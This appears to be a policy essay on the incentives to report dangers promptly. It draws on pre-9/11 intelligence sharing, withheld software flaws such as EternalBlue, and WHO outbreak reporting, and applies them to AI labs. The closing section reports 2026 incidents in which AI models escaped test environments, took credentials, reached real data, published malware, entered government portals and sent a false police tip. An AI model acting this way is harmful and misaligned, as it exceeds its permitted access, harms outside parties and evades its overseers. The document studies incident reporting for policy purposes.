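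The agencies worked under a "need to know" rule, which required people to show that they needed secret information before they received it. The rule limits how much a single spy can steal, but the 9/11 Commission objects in *How to Do It?*, its chapter of proposals, that it assumes someone can know in advance who will need the information. The New York investigators could not ask the CIA analyst about a visa they had never heard of. The NSA had undistributed information that would have helped identify Hazmi in January 2000, but somebody had to ask for it, and nobody did. An AI lab would have the same difficulty asking a competitor about an unfamiliar way for AI agents to escape their limits.

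Agencies also restricted what recipients could do with a report. Under originator control, the agency that produces a report must approve any further sharing. The NSA's restrictions were similar, except that approval had to come from the Justice Department office that had made itself the gatekeeper. At a briefing on 5 July 2001, officials from immigration, aviation, customs and other agencies heard about the terrorist threat but understood that they could not send advisories to their field offices. The immigration official asked for a summary that she could pass on, and never received one. The benefit of such control is that an agency may share a report it would otherwise withhold. A lab might likewise describe a weakness to a competitor only if the competitor agrees not to publish it. But a recipient who finds that someone else is in danger needs a quick way to get the restriction lifted.

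Overclassification means giving information a higher grade of secrecy than it needs. An official who overclassifies faces no penalty, although other people lose the use of the information. Even justified secrecy can remove useful details from a warning. On 6 August 2001, the president received a brief titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", which mentioned signs of preparations for hijackings and about 70 FBI investigations. The next day, a wider group of officials received a brief with the same title but without those details. The wider brief usually contained less, to protect intelligence sources. The 9/11 Commission recommended that report writers separate the facts from the methods used to obtain them, so that more people could read the facts. A lab could similarly explain how an agent escaped without naming a customer or revealing how it built the model.

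The 9/11 Commission found that officials risked criminal, civil and disciplinary sanctions for sharing information wrongly, but received few rewards for sharing it well and faced no punishment for not sharing it. In the reporting inequality, the cost C was high, the holder's benefit b was low, and the penalty for silence F was close to zero.

F remained low even after the attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. The CIA Office of Inspector General recommended that an outside board review some individuals' performance, but two successive CIA directors refused, as The Washington Times (2007) reported. There was a case for leniency, since the inspector general had found no lawbreaking or misconduct, and each of the 50 to 60 people who read the cables may have assumed that someone else had passed them on. Harsh punishment can also produce too many warnings. After the attacks, officials were so anxious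 not to repeat the mistake that they circulated practically every reported threat, however dubious, even to the president. An incentive to report therefore needs to discourage silence without rewarding people for sending everything.

An agency also has a claim on the president's attention and a reason to ask for a larger budget when it alone can tell the president something. The Commission describes agencies that felt they owned the information they had collected and guarded their "turf". The CIA and the NSA were still arguing over their respective powers well into 2001. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about penalties, because it shows general rivalry and does not show that anyone concealed Mihdhar's visa to protect a budget.

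Some of the failures had little to do with incentives. The inspector general attributed the delay in putting Mihdhar and Hazmi on the government's watchlist to excessive workload, unclear responsibilities and poor management. Less than a month before the Kuala Lumpur meeting, the CIA had reminded all its field offices of their duty to report suspects for the list. The agency also failed to combine reports it already had. In spring 2001 it was studying a suspected planner known as "Mukhtar". In June it received a report that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who turned out to be the main planner of the attacks, was recruiting people to travel to the United States. On 28 August, a cable revealed that Mukhtar was Mohammed's nickname, but nobody connected the reports.

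### Reforms and how they worked

Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the act created a director of national intelligence to coordinate the agencies and a National Counterterrorism Center to bring together their work on terrorism. It also required a government-wide system for sharing information about terrorism. The Commission had proposed a centre that would also plan operations, assign tasks to agencies and track their completion. It considered poor sharing a symptom of nobody having been in charge of a case like Mihdhar's.

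In January 2009, the director of national intelligence issued a directive that gave agencies a "responsibility to provide" information. They had to let authorised staff at other agencies discover that the information existed, and the agency refusing a request now had to justify itself, rather than the agency making it. Before the New York meeting in 2001, the FBI analyst had searched an intelligence database and found the NSA's reports, but she found nothing about the visa because the CIA had not distributed its own. Under the directive, a search like hers should at least have revealed that the CIA had more information.

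The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, added the sharing of terrorism information to its list of high-risk government activities in 2005 and removed it in 2017. Before removing an activity, GAO looks for committed leadership, sufficient resources, a plan, monitoring and demonstrated progress. The removal is therefore good evidence that agencies had built and were running a sharing system, but weaker evidence that somebody will act on the right warning in time.

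A 2009 plot showed how large that difference can be. On 25 December, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit, but his bomb failed to explode properly. The month before, his father had told the US embassy in Nigeria that he feared his son had come under the influence of extremists in Yemen. The embassy passed this on, and the National Counterterrorism Center had Abdulmutallab's name in its database. The government also had intelligence that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning attacks. President Obama's review concluded that analysts had access to the information they needed but failed to put it together. The State Department also believed at first that Abdulmutallab had no valid US visa, because his name had been misspelled.

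The reforms had made it easier for warnings to reach analysts, but nobody was clearly responsible for following up on this one. A shared database of AI incidents could fail in the same way unless someone is assigned to compare the reports and decide who should act.

Wide access also increases the risk of leaks. By 2010, the State Department was sharing many of its diplomatic cables on a network that hundreds of thousands of government staff could use. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 cables and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them that November. The State Department then cut the network's access to its cable database, which reduced legitimate sharing too.

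The Commission had proposed controlling access to each kind of data, instead of to a whole network, and recording who looked at what. The leak is better evidence against giving many people access without such controls than against sharing in general. A system for sharing dangerous-capability findings would need these controls from the start, since a leak could help an attacker and give labs a reason to stop contributing.

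### Keeping software flaws for use

Governments can also withhold a warning because the secret is useful. An intelligence agency that finds an unknown flaw in widely used software can tell the maker, which can then fix it for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into an adversary's computers. Security experts call such a flaw a zero-day because the maker has had no time to fix it.

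The US government decides whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it for its own use through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" are the different agencies' interests in the decision). The process's charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), makes disclosure the default unless there is a "demonstrable" and "overriding" interest in using the flaw.

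An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA with a recommendation. The secretariat notifies the other agencies, and those with an interest can agree or object. If they cannot agree, an interagency Equities Review Board decides, by a vote if necessary. Its members consider how widely people use the software, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and how valuable it is for intelligence or police work. They also consider the effects on companies and on relations with other countries. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year.

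When it published the charter, the White House said the participants include agencies responsible for protection, as well as the State and Commerce departments. Their presence gives some weight to W, the benefit to everyone else. But the board meets in secret, and the software's maker and users have no representative on it. Some flaws also escape review, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

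The most damaging known case of an agency withholding a software flaw involved EternalBlue, an NSA tool for breaking into Windows computers. Former officials told the Washington Post that the NSA had used it for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May, attackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments.

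If the NSA had disclosed the flaw when it first found it, users would have had years to install the repair. Defenders of the NSA can point out that the victims had not installed it in the 59 days it had been available. A warning does work only if people act on it, but this is a weak defence of the NSA's earlier silence. Most of the damage also fell on people outside the agency.

The argument for keeping a flaw secret depends largely on the chance that someone else will find or steal it. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of a stockpile of such flaws each year. If that rate stayed constant, outsiders would have about a 25 percent chance of finding a given flaw within five years. At 30 percent a year, the chance would be 83 percent. AI is likely to raise the rate, because different groups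 can use similar models to search the same software. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the process must change to handle the large number of flaws AI will uncover.

Official figures are of little use for judging how well the process works. The latest available are for fiscal year 2023, in the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public that year. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were from earlier years and had been reconsidered, so about a quarter of the disclosures came after a delay. The number that makers then repaired is unknown because the intelligence agencies do not track it.

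The law, as published by GovInfo, has the number of flaws that agencies submitted for review go to Congress in a classified report. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate what share the government disclosed. Thirty-nine disclosures would be a high share of 45 submissions but a low share of 400. In 2015, the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but this figure did not show how long it had used them first. Rules for AI labs could avoid this problem by requiring them to publish how many incidents they found, how many they reported, and how long they took to report them.

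In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house to coordinate warnings about security flaws found by AI and get them repaired, as Hale (2026) reported in *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*. Experts thought the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide which repairs to make first, according to Geller (2026) in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*. Companies that send findings to a government with its own hackers have reason to ask whether officials might exploit a flaw before the software's maker can repair it. Labs may have the same worry about reporting dangerous capabilities. A binding government promise to use such reports only for protection would give labs one less reason to withhold them.

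## Disease outbreaks: when reporting brings punishment

When a government reports a disease outbreak, the countries it warns may close their borders to its people and goods. The CIA had no reason to fear such retaliation when it failed to tell the FBI about Mihdhar's visa. In 1991, Peru reported an outbreak of cholera, and its South American neighbours immediately banned its food. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in illness and lost work, according to *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2006).

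### SARS in 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) began in Guangdong, a province in southern China, on 16 November 2002. On 27 November, a system that scans online news for signs of disease alerted the World Health Organization (WHO) to a possible influenza outbreak in the region. WHO asked the Chinese government for more information, but the government dismissed the request (Ge 2025, *Empowered by Information*). WHO asked again on 10 February 2003, after Hong Kong media had reported an epidemic of unusual pneumonia. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* dates China's report of 300 cases and 5 deaths to 11 February, 87 days after the outbreak began.

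Later that month, an infected doctor from Guangdong spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 other people, some of whom carried the disease abroad. WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March. Chinese scientists had found evidence in February that a new coronavirus caused the disease, but the government did not let WHO teams into Guangdong until early April. SARS reached 29 countries and infected more than 8,000 people. Laxminarayan and Malani think an earlier report could have saved many hundreds of lives. That would be most of the 774 deaths in WHO's final count, but the estimate is plausible because nearly all the international spread came after the doctor's trip.

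International rules at the time required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had not broken them. WHO had heard of the outbreak in November but had no authority to warn other countries without China's consent.

Accounts differ on how much the central government knew. Laxminarayan and Malani write that Guangdong's health authorities told the national ministry about a cluster of cases in November. Think Global Health, a health policy website, emphasises that local officials played down the outbreak, probably to protect the economy and avoid disrupting important political meetings. Both accounts could be true, since officials can report a few unusual cases and still conceal how serious they are. In April 2003, a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that Beijing's hospitals had far more SARS patients than the government had admitted. The government removed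 the health minister and the mayor of Beijing over the concealment only after he had exposed it.

### What the 2005 regulations require

WHO's members had been slowly revising the International Health Regulations since 1995, and the SARS outbreak led them to finish. The revised regulations, adopted in 2005 and in force since June 2007, cover 196 countries. Countries agree to report outbreaks early, and in return other countries limit measures that harm trade. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* traces this bargain to an 1851 conference on cholera.

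The process starts with an assessment. A government that learns of an urgent health event has 48 hours to consider four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing the assessment. It must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS. The fourth question is awkward because it makes the likelihood of punishment one of the grounds for requiring a report.

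WHO can also act on unofficial sources, such as news reports or messages from doctors. It normally has to consult the government concerned and ask it to verify the information. The government must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses WHO's offer to work together, WHO may tell other countries what it knows "when justified by the magnitude of the public health risk".

Other countries also have a duty not to go beyond WHO's advice unless they have scientific grounds and no reasonable alternative would disrupt travel and trade less.

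| Duty | Time limit | What WHO can do if a country ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Assess an urgent event | 48 hours | Ask about reports from unofficial sources |
| Notify WHO | 24 hours after the assessment | Inform other countries if the risk is large enough |
| Answer a request to verify information | 24 hours for a first reply | Inform other countries if the risk is large enough |
| Explain measures that seriously disrupt travel or trade | 48 hours after they start | Ask the country to reconsider, and publicise the measures |

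All four duties are legally binding, but WHO cannot fine a country that ignores them, and a dispute goes to arbitration only if both countries agree. WHO's recommendations during an emergency are not binding. The rules with the most practical force are therefore those that let WHO act without a government's cooperation, for example by gathering unofficial information, publishing it and declaring an international emergency.

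The limits on travel and trade restrictions are much weaker. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) reports that 47 countries imposed barriers against WHO's advice during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and more than 40 did so during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. WHO had the power to name these countries publicly but did not use it in either case. Worsnop finds this understandable because WHO depends on the same governments for money and cooperation.

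WHO's warnings may cause some of the restrictions. Only two countries imposed restrictions before WHO declared Ebola an international emergency, and the largest number did so in the first two weeks after the declaration. The epidemic was already at crisis level by then, so countries might have been reacting to the disease and not to WHO. But Worsnop found the same pattern after accounting for the outbreak's severity and media attention.

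### Sanctions, help and the incentive to search

Laxminarayan and Malani model a country that first decides how much to spend on looking for outbreaks and then, if it finds one, whether to report it. Reporting brings trade and travel restrictions, which they call sanctions. It also brings medical help, which makes it less likely that the outbreak will grow into an epidemic. The country can hide an outbreak but not an epidemic. It reports if

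S ≤ (p − p′) × E

where S is the cost of sanctions, p is the chance of an epidemic if the country fights the outbreak alone, p′ is the chance with outside help, and E is what an epidemic would cost the country. This is the earlier reporting inequality with medical help as the main benefit to the holder.

Suppose an epidemic would cost a country 1,000. The chance of an epidemic is 60 percent if nobody notices the outbreak, 50 percent if the country fights it alone, and 20 percent if it gets help. Help is worth (0.5 − 0.2) × 1,000 = 300, so the country reports the outbreak if sanctions would cost less than 300. Sanctions also change how much the country gains by finding an outbreak, as the table shows.

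| Cost of sanctions | Does the country report? | What it gains by finding the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Yes | 400 − 100 = 300 |
| 250 | Yes | 400 − 250 = 150 |
| 400 | No | 100 |

When sanctions rise from 100 to 250, the country still reports the outbreaks it finds, but it gains half as much from looking for them. If the chance of an outbreak is 10 percent a year, a perfect surveillance system is worth 30 a year to the country when sanctions are 100 and 15 when they are 250. Counting the outbreaks that countries conceal would miss those that go undetected because countries search less.

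Paying for surveillance does little in this model. A country that receives free laboratory equipment cuts its own spending by the same amount, unless the gift is larger than what it would have spent. Donors could insist on seeing all the results, but this can give a country that would rather stay silent less reason to look for outbreaks. If sanctions cost 400 and the country must disclose whatever it finds, finding an outbreak gains it 400 − 400 = 0, compared with 100 if it could keep the outbreak secret.

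A penalty for failing to report an outbreak would help in principle. WHO learns of the failure only when an epidemic breaks out, and it cannot tell whether the government knew about the earlier outbreak. The penalty would therefore fall on governments that missed an outbreak as well as those that hid one, giving both a reason to look for outbreaks. But it would be hard to carry out, because by then the country is suffering an epidemic and has already lost much of its trade. Further sanctions would add little, and few governments would want to withhold aid.

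Laxminarayan and Malani's most surprising result is that restrictions based on suspicion, which they call preemptive sanctions, encourage reporting. In November 2005, for example, the United States banned poultry from a Canadian province because its birds had influenza, although nobody had reported human cases there. Suppose a country that reports an outbreak loses 400 to sanctions but receives help worth 300. If a silent country has a 30 percent chance of suffering the same sanctions, it loses 0.3 × 400 = 120 on average. Reporting then adds only 280 to its expected losses from sanctions, which is less than the help is worth, so the country reports.

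WHO could build on this by offering to inspect countries that claim to have no outbreak. Low-risk countries would accept to clear themselves, which would start the unravelling described earlier. Laxminarayan and Malani acknowledge that WHO has never had the staff or money for inspections on that scale.

The risk of a false positive test also discourages countries from reporting, because it would bring sanctions but no useful medical help, as there is no outbreak to control. More accurate tests would therefore make countries more willing to report. False rumours about a silent country encourage it to report, because they make silence more damaging. WHO checked 40 rumours of avian influenza in early 2004 and found that 31 were false. Laxminarayan and Malani regard such errors as partly useful, because they give countries a reason to invite inspectors. But they are also unfair to countries with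 nothing to report, and a government that often suffers from them may come to distrust the system.

### A test with meningitis in Africa

Two policy changes made part of this theory testable. In *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) studied the reports of bacterial meningitis that 54 African countries made to WHO.

The first change gave governments another reason not to report outbreaks. After a meningitis outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated from 1988. The vaccine cost $55, too much for many travellers, and the Saudi authorities reportedly concentrated on people from countries where the disease was common. A government that reported meningitis could make the journey harder for its own pilgrims.

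The second change rewarded reporting by making it a condition of getting subsidised vaccine. In 1996, after a large outbreak in sub-Saharan Africa, WHO and its partners began supplying the vaccine to countries that could show their weekly cases had passed a set threshold.

Laxminarayan and colleagues looked at whether each country reported any cases in a given year. Under the Saudi rule, an additional 5.0 percent of countries (two or three of the 54) stopped reporting each year, compared with the earlier trend. After the vaccine scheme began, 6.2 percent more countries reported each year. They used measles as a comparison because neither policy affected the incentive to report it, and measles reporting showed no similar changes.

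Reports fell mainly in countries that had previously reported few meningitis cases and so could more believably claim to have none. If vaccinating pilgrims had caused the fall by preventing outbreaks, reports should also have fallen in the countries with the most meningitis. The later rise in reports was larger outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a history of meningitis outbreaks. A standard reporting method that WHO introduced in 1996 might explain some of that rise, but better methods should have helped most inside the belt.

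The evidence that the reward affected reporting is stronger than the evidence that the punishment did. When measles is used as the comparison, the rise after 1996 is 6.6 percent a year and clearly significant, but the fall under the Saudi rule shrinks to 3.4 percent and is only marginally significant. Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that a study of this kind cannot prove causation. The study also measured whether countries reported, not how quickly, so it is weak evidence on delay.

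After H5N1 avian influenza spread, some countries began paying farmers for birds the authorities had to slaughter, so that reporting sick animals would not ruin a farmer. *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance* describes a proposed global fund that would similarly pay countries for reporting. It also notes that compensation works less well in poor countries, where farmers may have no record of the animals they own and the state may have no money ready.

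### Countries that cannot report and countries that will not

Some outbreaks are reported late because nobody has recognised them, not because anyone fears punishment. The West African Ebola epidemic began in Guinea in December 2013, but nobody recognised it until March 2014. Guinea had too few trained health workers and collected much of its disease data on paper, according to *Lessons learned for surveillance system strengthening through capacity building and partnership engagement*. Promising Guinea a reward for reporting would not have brought an earlier warning unless someone had first paid for the means to detect the disease.

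In a 2019 study, Worsnop used data on how promptly countries reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 to try to separate inability to report from unwillingness. The study found evidence that unwillingness also causes delay, so better laboratories and surveillance may not be enough to get outbreaks reported promptly.

Even with good dates, it is hard to measure how much of a reporting delay comes from inability and how much from unwillingness. The time a country takes to discover an outbreak mostly depends on its ability, and the time between discovery and announcement should depend more on its willingness. But an official announcement often has to wait for a laboratory result as well as for permission. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* notes that WHO's verification generally required both laboratory confirmation and the consent of national authorities.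 A delay caused by slow laboratory work can therefore be mistaken for government reluctance, and a government that is reluctant to report can blame its laboratory.

In a 2015 survey of the national offices responsible for contact with WHO, 45 percent had concerns about whether their reports would stay confidential, 40 percent worried that reporting a possible emergency would damage their country's image, and 33 percent worried about tourism or trade, according to PreventionWeb's *Preparedness efforts for health threats*. Some offices with these worries presumably reported anyway.

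The same pressures exist within countries. An epidemiologist interviewed for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* had investigated a cholera outbreak in a tourist town whose officials did not want to declare it. A national government can meet every deadline in the regulations and still warn nobody if local officials never tell it about an outbreak.

### When WHO can publish without consent

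The 2005 regulations made concealment less useful because WHO could now publish what a government was hiding. Ge models the effect with three participants: a country with an outbreak, WHO, and a group of powerful countries. WHO can detect the outbreak on its own, but the powerful countries know only what they are told. They then decide how much help to send and how far to close their borders.

Other countries' decision depends on how closely their interests are tied to the affected country's. If the ties are close, the epidemic disrupts them too, so they benefit from sending help, and closing the border hurts them as well. In the model, a fully integrated country receives twice as much help during a severe outbreak as a fully isolated one. Border restrictions are highest for the isolated country and fall to zero for the integrated one.

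Closely connected countries therefore report whether or not WHO can publish, since reporting brings them plenty of help and few restrictions. Isolated countries conceal outbreaks when WHO needs their consent to publish. When WHO can publish without their consent, these countries expect restrictions anyway, so they lose little more by reporting first. WHO still has to be willing to publish without consent, even though a government it embarrasses may obstruct later investigations.

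Ge tested this with 2,874 outbreak notices that WHO published between 1996 and 2020, measuring each country's isolation by how far its United Nations votes were from those of the United States. After the reform, notices increased more for countries that voted less like the United States. The direction of this result is consistent, but its size depends heavily on the statistical controls. A country one point further away on the voting scale had a relative increase of about 8 percent in the simplest version of the analysis and about 38 percent in the fullest. These percentages apply to each country's yearly number of notices plus one.

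To check whether notices increased only because WHO could now publish over governments' objections, Ge removed those that showed no sign of government cooperation, and the result held. It was also stronger for diseases that alarm travellers than for those that vaccines prevent, as one would expect if fear of border closures explains the change. Distance from China or Russia had no such effect. Ge concludes that the reform got more information out of isolated countries, but that these countries also face stronger restrictions and receive little help.

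Carnegie and Carson (2023) argue for the opposite remedy in *Scared to Share*. They say that fighting pandemics requires secrecy because openness deters people from sharing sensitive information. The worries about confidentiality in the 2015 survey support their argument. But secrecy has a limit in an epidemic, because doctors abroad must know which symptoms to look for. A confidential first report followed by a public warning would keep some of the advantages of each approach.

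### Wuhan and Omicron

The first reports of COVID-19 tested WHO's right to use unofficial sources. On 30 December 2019, health officials in the Chinese city of Wuhan sent hospitals internal notices about patients with pneumonia of unknown cause. The notices leaked online, and ProMED, an email service for disease experts, circulated the news. The next day, WHO's office in China found a statement on the Wuhan health commission's website, and WHO staff elsewhere saw the ProMED message. WHO therefore learned of the cluster without a notification from China.

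WHO asked China on 1 January 2020 to verify the cluster. China replied on 3 January that there were 44 patients, taking about twice the 24 hours the regulations allow. WHO published a notice on 5 January, five days after it first heard of the cluster. With SARS, 105 days passed between the first alert to WHO and WHO's global warning.

WHO learned from unofficial sources that something was wrong, but those sources could not replace clinical records and virus samples, which only people inside China had. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the disease was spreading between people. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus in early January, but other countries could not see its genome until a team in Shanghai released it on 11 January. The authorities ordered that team's laboratory to close the next day. In Wuhan, police had already reprimanded Li Wenliang,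 a doctor who had warned colleagues about the illness.

In November 2021, South African scientists found a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus, and the country reported it to WHO on 24 November. The next day, Britain announced that it would suspend flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries. The European Union and the United States soon imposed restrictions too. WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November and advised against travel bans. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in detecting variants.

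The variant was already present outside South Africa. Dutch health officials later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report. Some of the first restrictions therefore targeted the country that had looked hardest for variants but left out other countries where this one was spreading. By the time the United States lifted its ban on 31 December, Omicron was causing most US infections.

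Governments that imposed bans could reply that they knew very little in the first days and that even a short delay might help hospitals prepare. Laxminarayan and Malani also accept that travel restrictions can slow a disease. The harm comes from imposing restrictions on a country because it reported. If Britain had applied the same rules to every country with similar travel links until it knew where the variant was, South Africa would have lost less by reporting first.

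South Africa's scientists kept reporting after the country had been punished for it once, and in 2022 they identified two more forms of Omicron. They had professional reasons to publish that a trade ministry would not share. A government with weaker scientific institutions might well have withheld later findings.

### Changes since the pandemic

WHO's members amended the regulations in June 2024. The United States had proposed strengthening WHO's power to distribute information, while some African governments worried that border restrictions could follow, as Ge notes. The amendments created a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", a committee to help countries carry out the rules, and a mechanism to coordinate funding. They took effect in September 2025, but not for the United States, which had rejected them that July.

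Money for laboratories and surveillance should help countries in Guinea's position. The amendments did much less about the incentive problem, since WHO still has no penalty for governments that conceal outbreaks or punish other countries for reporting them.

The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that members adopted in May 2025, comes closer to offering a reward. Under a planned annex, countries would share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, and participating manufacturers would give WHO access to a fifth of the vaccines, tests and treatments they produce during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. This resembles the meningitis scheme, but it rewards sharing samples in general and does not guarantee more to the country that shares first. The agreement cannot be signed until countries have adopted the annex, and it comes into force only after 60 countries have ratified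 it. It also gives WHO's staff no power to order countries to ban or admit travellers, so it would not have protected South Africa.

The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after giving notice. It had been WHO's largest funder, and the right to publish without consent is less useful if WHO has less money to detect outbreaks. The United States can still read WHO's warnings and restrict travel in response, so its departure does not by itself undo the effect that Ge describes. But the departure weakens the expectation that countries that demand reports from others will also accept a duty to report.

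### What applies to AI

A lab that reports an incident can end up in South Africa's position. Customers may leave and regulators may restrict its models, while competitors with similar agents continue as before because they reported nothing. A government could respond to the first report by requiring every lab with comparable systems to search for the same fault. The lab that reported would then bear no more of the burden than the others, and no lab could avoid the search by staying silent.

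The meningitis scheme suggests offering something valuable only to those who report. Technical help would probably be a weak reward for an AI lab. In Laxminarayan and Malani's model, outside help matters less to a country with ample medical resources of its own, and the leading labs already employ many of the people best able to investigate their incidents. Labs might value things they cannot produce themselves, such as other labs' reports or a reduced penalty.

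Governments also have powers over companies that WHO lacks over states. They can fine a lab, inspect its records and stop it from selling a model, so they can punish it for hiding an incident separately from the incident itself. Laxminarayan and Malani cite a 1994 paper by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showing that reducing penalties for companies that report their employees' crimes can keep the fear of punishment from discouraging reports. Such penalties are much harder to apply across borders, where a government that learns of a danger from its own labs must decide whether to warn other countries, as it does with an outbreak.

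A company that already faces ruin if a concealed danger causes a disaster has little more to lose from a fine. Laxminarayan and Malani found the same weakness in sanctions. Penalties for concealment are therefore likely to work best when inspectors can discover it before a disaster happens.

Early discovery is harder with AI than with disease. Patients go to hospital, doctors talk and reporters notice, so a government cannot hide a large epidemic for long. Some AI incidents leave similar traces. For example, an agent that breaks into a server may appear in the owner's logs. But those logs rarely show why the agent did it, just as the news from Wuhan did not show how the virus spread.

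WHO's right to publish outbreak information without a government's consent puts pressure on governments because WHO can learn of outbreaks from other sources. A dangerous AI capability may leave no trace outside the lab, and its first visible effect might be the disaster a warning was supposed to prevent. An AI authority with the same right would therefore put little pressure on a lab unless it could test the model itself or hear from people who had tested it.

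## How late AI companies reported their incidents in 2026

Between April and August 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered or misused other organisations' computer systems, mostly during tests. None of the four companies told the public about any of these incidents before 21 July, and in most cases the company itself did not know before then. The table gives the dates of the main cases, with the Medicare dates in Australian time.

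| Case | Event | Company found out | Affected party learned of it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July, after probing in May | About a week after the break-in | Not stated | 21 July |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September (emailed 10 September) | 24 September |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
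| Anthropic model in a fourth incident | Not stated | After 30 July | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Meta model at another company | Not stated | Late July | Not stated | By 7 August |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | End of July | Not stated | By 19 September |
| Anthropic agents' 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By early October | Early October | 9 October |
| Anthropic model's false tip to police | 18 July | After mid-September | 7 October | 9 October |

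### What the models did

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the site's live systems. Three days after the disclosure, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published a notice to businesses and government bodies about the incident. By then the Medicare break-in was five weeks old, and neither the agency nor OpenAI had noticed it.

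According to Information Age, the agent in the Medicare case had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model reached four Australian government systems in June. By October, OpenAI had reported a sixth government site.

Anthropic's first three incidents happened in tests that the evaluator Irregular helped run. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left the connection open. In the most serious incident, a model took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another model published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The third model broke into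 one company's application and stopped after concluding that the company was real.

In a similar case in May, Google's Gemini models got onto the open web during a cybersecurity test by Irregular and entered three companies' servers, reportedly without retrieving any information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing.

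The cases Anthropic published in October were milder. Its agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after practice versions of websites failed to load, according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026). The department had processed none of them when reviewers found the activity, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026). Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (ABC News, 2026).

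### When nobody was looking

Five of the cases have enough dates to compare the wait before the company knew with the waits afterwards.

| Case | From event to discovery | From discovery to telling the affected party | From discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About a week | Not stated | Two weeks at most |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days |
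| Anthropic's first three incidents | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days |
| Gemini | Two to three months | Not stated | About seven weeks |
| False tip to police | More than two months | Less than three weeks | Three weeks at most |

Detecting the incident probably accounted for the largest part of the total delay in every case except the Hugging Face one. This part was also the easiest to avoid, at least for Anthropic. The company began reviewing its test records on 23 July, found signs of trouble that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest had been in those records since April. Anthropic acknowledges that it would have found the problem sooner if it had monitored the tests as they ran or read the records more thoroughly afterwards.

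Searching is harder than that timetable suggests. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500, so a spot check of a few hundred runs would almost certainly have missed them. OpenAI had billions of runs to search, and according to Bot Mutiny, it estimated the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at more than half a million dollars a day. If a lab pays this much to search and then suffers for what it finds, it has the weak incentive to search that Polinsky and Shavell described.

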